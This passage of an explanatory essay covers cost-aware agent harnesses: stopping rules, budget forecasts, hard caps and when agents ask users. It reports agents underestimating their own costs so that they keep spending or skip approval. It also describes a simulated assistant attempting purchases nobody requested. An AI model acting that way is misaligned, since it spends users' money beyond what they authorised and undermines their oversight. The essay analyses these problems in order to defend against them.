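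If an agent reported only the typical cost of $5, this job would look like a certain gain of $45. The risk appears only at the upper end of the range. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, like TokenCast's, would be "$5 to $300", while a range covering only the middle 70% of cases would be "$5 to $5".

Once the work is under way, the agent should continue if

chance of success × value of the result > expected remaining cost.

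Money already spent isn't part of this rule. After spending $20 without finishing, the agent knows it has the expensive version of the job and would need another $280 to get a $50 result, so it should stop. If it had already spent $260, it should finish, because another $40 would produce the $50 result.

The agent should evaluate a cheaper method the same way. If a smaller model always costs $12 and succeeds 90% of the time, it gains 0.9 × $50 − $12 = $33 on average. That is more than the main model gains when run to the end, but less than it gains with a $20 limit. The agent therefore has to decide when it would give up on each method before it can compare them.

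Asking makes sense when the user may know something the agent doesn't, such as a deadline that makes the result worth $500. If there is such a deadline one time in five, asking before giving up at $20 gains $500 − $280 = $220 in those cases, or an average of $44 each time the agent asks. Only one job in ten reaches that point, so the user rarely has to answer.

### Stopping when the agent predicts failure

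Lin and colleagues tried the simplest stopping rule on their recorded runs, ending a run the first time the agent answered "impossible". Across all four tasks, this saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model. It also stopped some runs that would have succeeded, which lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The results varied widely between tasks. The table gives the range across the five models.

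| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 7% to 51% | 0% |
| Search | 0% to 19% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Puzzle | 11% to 48% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 3.9% to 14.8% |

The last column understates how common false aborts were. Lin and colleagues describe it as a share of the answers given during successful runs, but the counts seem to include answers from failed runs too. For example, Qwen's figure for the puzzle is based on 1,038 answers, although Qwen solved only about nine puzzles.

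The column also counts answers rather than runs, which are what a user cares about. In the warehouse task, each model gave ten answers per run, and 64 of the 128 runs could meet their target. GPT-5.2's 176 false alarms must have come from at least 18 of those 64 runs, so the rule would have ended at least 28% of the runs that were going to succeed. The overall drop in success is small because it averages the warehouse task with three others that had hardly any false alarms.

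Software repair, the most realistic task, had no false alarms, and Gemini's alarms saved half the tokens of its failed runs. But the researchers sampled only about eight points per run. A live harness that asked for an estimate after every turn would give the agent more chances both to spot a failing run and to raise a false alarm.

Whether such a rule is worth using depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 repairs cost $5 each and 30 of them fail. Stopping the failures early might save half their cost, or $75. If the rule also stops two repairs that would have succeeded, and each was worth $50, the user loses $100 worth of results to save $75. If each was worth $20, the user loses only $40 worth. These figures leave out the cost of the tokens the agent uses to make the estimates. For valuable work, a harness could ask the user whether to continue after the first "impossible" estimate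 instead of stopping.

### Stopping when a forecast exceeds the budget

Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 of GPT-5.4's software repairs to test a rule that checks TokenCast's forecast after each call and ends the run if the forecast total exceeds the budget. They compared the rule with a fixed budget, which lets every run continue until it finishes or reaches the limit.

The forecast could be the low end, middle or high end of the range. For each budget, a program chose the one that used the fewest tokens on other runs while letting at least as many of them finish as the fixed budget did. Stopping when the high end exceeds the budget would end many runs that would have stayed within it, while waiting until the low end exceeds it causes far fewer of these false aborts. A cautious harness might therefore warn the user when the high end exceeds the budget and abandon the work only when the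 low end does.

The table shows three of the seven budgets.

| | 174,000 tokens | 277,000 tokens | 604,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that finished, fixed budget | 30.2% | 59.7% | 89.9% |
| Runs that finished, TokenCast | 30.2% | 59.7% | 89.9% |
| Runs that finished, agent's own estimates | 19.4% | 38.2% | 79.9% |
| Tokens per run, fixed budget | 154,700 | 210,400 | 280,700 |
| Tokens per run, TokenCast | 101,100 | 165,000 | 258,800 |
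| Tokens per run, agent's own estimates | 162,000 | 272,100 | 492,900 |

TokenCast used 21.3% fewer tokens on average over the seven budgets, saving 34.6% at the tightest and 7.8% at the loosest. The savings come from runs that would have hit the limit anyway, which are much more common under a tight budget. Using GPT-5.4's own estimates was worse than having no forecast, because fewer runs finished and asking for an estimate after every call used more tokens than it saved.

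A run counted as finished if it reached its recorded end, whether or not it fixed the bug. The replay therefore can't show how many bugs the agent would have fixed under each rule. Like Lin and colleagues' test, it also used recorded runs, so it doesn't show how a live agent would behave if it knew that a high forecast would end its run.

### When a question is worth the interruption

The case for asking rests on the chance that the user will say no. A harness should ask when

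share of requests the user wouldn't want × chance the user notices × money saved by refusing > price of the interruption.

An experiment described below gives a lower limit for that price. People who had to approve all 18 actions of a simulated agent spent about eight seconds on each, which is worth 13 cents at $60 an hour. They had nothing else to do, so someone who has to leave other work and then return to it might lose more time, perhaps two minutes, or $2. Waiting can also add to the bill. If a reply takes six minutes, a five-minute cache will have expired, and the last call of the sixty-call example would cost about $1.23 more.

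If an interruption costs $2, one request in twenty is unwanted, and the user always notices the unwanted ones, the agent should ask about any job that costs more than $40. If an interruption costs 13 cents, the threshold falls to $2.60.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when an agent should pause partway through a job so the user can check its work. The model weighs the time spent checking against the time lost if an early mistake spoils later steps. It works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, this schedule reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

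The model covers only time, but the same reasoning works for money. Suppose a job has ten steps that cost $2 each, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If the user checks only at the end, the agent will have to redo an average of 2.4 steps, ignoring any mistakes made while redoing them. With another check after step five, the average falls to 1.4. The extra check saves about $1.94, so it is just about worth two minutes of the user's time. If each step cost two cents, the check would save about two cents.

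Another approach is to limit the number of questions an agent can ask. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), agents had a fixed allowance of optional questions, and confirmations required by policy did not count toward the limit. When the allowance ran out, the agent received a notice to proceed using the information it had, the policy's defaults and its own judgment. That instruction is reasonable for a question about someone's taste in shoes but not for one about spending $300, so large expenses should count as required confirmations. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) has a rule that would achieve this, under which an agent that doesn't know whether it is authorized to take an outside action may ask but may not act.

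### What the request should contain

Many approval prompts don't give the user enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A prompt can also fail to show the cost of a command, since a single line can start a program that sends more than a thousand paid requests.

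A more useful request might read: "Analyzing the other 1,367 images will probably cost $320 and could cost $450. I could analyze a random 100 for about $24, or use a cheaper model for about $60 with more mistakes. We can't get the money back, but I can stop at any point and keep the finished results." Some of these figures are invented. The request gives the user a cost range and two alternatives, and explains what can't be undone. If the agent has already spent money, the request should include that amount too.

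The agent should also ask about the job as a whole. *WiFiPenTester* (2026) describes a tool for testing wireless network security. The tool shows the operator an estimated token count and price before every call to a language model. Its developers added this step after an earlier system used up its credits unexpectedly. Asking before every call might work for a tool that makes a few calls, but an agent that makes 200 calls at five cents each would ask 200 times, and each request would look harmless even though the whole job costs $10.

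Agents could include resource estimates in some of the questions they already ask. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), when Claude Code stopped by itself, 35% of the time it was to offer the user a choice between approaches, compared with 11% to get approval for an action. If the agent gave a range of likely resource use for each approach, the user could take it into account without an extra interruption.

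### How carefully people answer

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. A study of 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

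The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But other studies support the same conclusion. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on the code. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

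When users overlook bad requests, asking is worthwhile only for larger sums. If an interruption costs $2 and one request in twenty is unwanted, the threshold for asking rises from $40 to about $235 when the user notices 17% of bad requests, and to $800 when the user notices 5%. The better response to inattention is to ask less often, so that users still read the requests they get, rather than to let an agent spend $700 without asking. Users may also notice a dollar amount more easily than a dangerous command.

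Users seem to look harder at some kinds of request than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. They surely reject some plans because they disagree with the design, not because they read more closely, but a plan is still a sensible place for a cost estimate.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to testing cost-based permission requests. In the experiment, 113 people without software jobs supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant tried to make two purchases that nobody had requested, and the prompt showed the price of each. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only those that a model had flagged, and the third set its own rules in advance.

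| | Approved every action | Model flagged actions | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |

Across the three groups, 49% of the people who saw the insurance request approved it, and 43% approved the lounge pass, which cost twice as much in imaginary money. The two products also differ in other ways, so the price may not explain even this small gap.

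In the third group, 31 of the 35 people chose "ask" as their spending rule, which put off the decision until the prompt appeared. A rule with dollar limits, such as "allow up to $10 and never more than $50", might have settled more cases in advance, but the experiment offered only "allow", "ask" and "never". The prices were also exact, and it is still unknown how people would respond to an estimate such as "probably $12, but possibly $90".

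### Approval settings in current agents

Since August 2026, Claude Code has started new sessions in auto mode on several subscription plans. In this mode, a separate model checks each tool call and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Users and administrators can also write rules that allow an action, deny it or require Claude Code to ask first. Yan notes that these rules can cover tools, commands, file paths and web domains, and that Codex similarly combines approval modes, fixed policies and a sandbox.

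These settings control which kinds of action an agent may take, but not how much it may spend. A query that reads an entire data warehouse is neither destructive nor aimed outside the company, so it could pass every check. The token budget that Codex introduced in test versions limits only the tokens the model itself uses. A user who wants to limit spending generally has to set the limit with the company that bills them, and even then the bill can exceed it, as it did for the developer who set a $600 limit and was billed $812.

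The automated check could presumably use a cost estimate if the harness supplied one. The check already looks up some facts before deciding, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. A dry run of a database query would be a similar lookup.

Many experienced users supervise by watching instead of approving. Anthropic found that people let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions when they were new to it and in over 40% after 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Of all interruptions, 17% were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. A running total of money and time would help these users more than another request for approval, though it can't help anyone who has left the agent to work overnight.

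### Whether a hard cap makes estimates unnecessary

A user could set a hard spending cap instead of relying on the agent's estimates. In the $50 example, a $20 cap alone raises the average gain from $15.50 to $38.50 a job. A perfect forecast would let the agent avoid starting the $300 jobs, which would raise the average gain to 0.9 × $45 = $40.50. The forecast is therefore worth at most $2 a job to a user who already has the $20 cap.

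But the user has to know where to put it.

| Cap | Average gain |
|---|---|
| $4 | −$4.00 |
| $20 | $38.50 |
| $100 | $30.50 |
| $280 | $12.50 |
| None | $15.50 |

A $4 cap stops every run just before it finishes. A $280 cap is worse than no cap, because it stops the expensive runs when spending another $20 would have produced a result worth $50. Choosing a $20 cap therefore also requires an estimate, though that estimate can come from records rather than from the agent.

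Real costs are also more spread out than $5 or $300, so any cap will end some useful runs. In the replay by Ouyang and colleagues, a fixed budget of 174,000 tokens left so many runs unfinished that the total came to about 512,000 tokens per finished run, compared with about 312,000 under a budget of 604,000. The tighter budget still reduced total token use, and using forecasts to stop hopeless runs sooner lowered its 512,000 figure to about 335,000.

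BigQuery's limit on bytes avoids this waste because users pay nothing for a query that would exceed it, whereas a token cap takes effect only after the user has paid for the tokens.

A cap also limits only what it measures. The agent or the harness has to estimate other resource use in advance, such as the load on a shared database or the time a rented server will keep running.

### Why the cap must not depend on the agent's estimate

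Estimates can't replace the cap either, because agents tend to underestimate the tokens they will need. If the agent on the $300 job always expects to need another $5, it will carry on under the rule for continuing, since $5 is less than $50. It will make the same choice after every $5, about sixty times, and each choice will look sensible. If the harness raised the cap to match each new estimate, the cap would never stop the run.

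Underestimating costs also keeps an agent from asking permission when it should. If an agent must ask before any job it estimates at $20 or more, and its estimates are a fifth of the true cost, it won't ask about a job that costs less than $100.

The harness can guard against this by measuring actual spending. It could ask the user when either the upper end of the estimate or the amount already spent passes $20. The second condition would stop the $300 job at $20 whatever the agent had predicted. The cap should be based on the value of the task and the cost of similar jobs in the past, and only the user should be able to raise it. A request to raise it should include the agent's earlier estimates, because a request for another $5 may seem reasonable until the user sees that the agent said the same thing at $5, $10 and $15.
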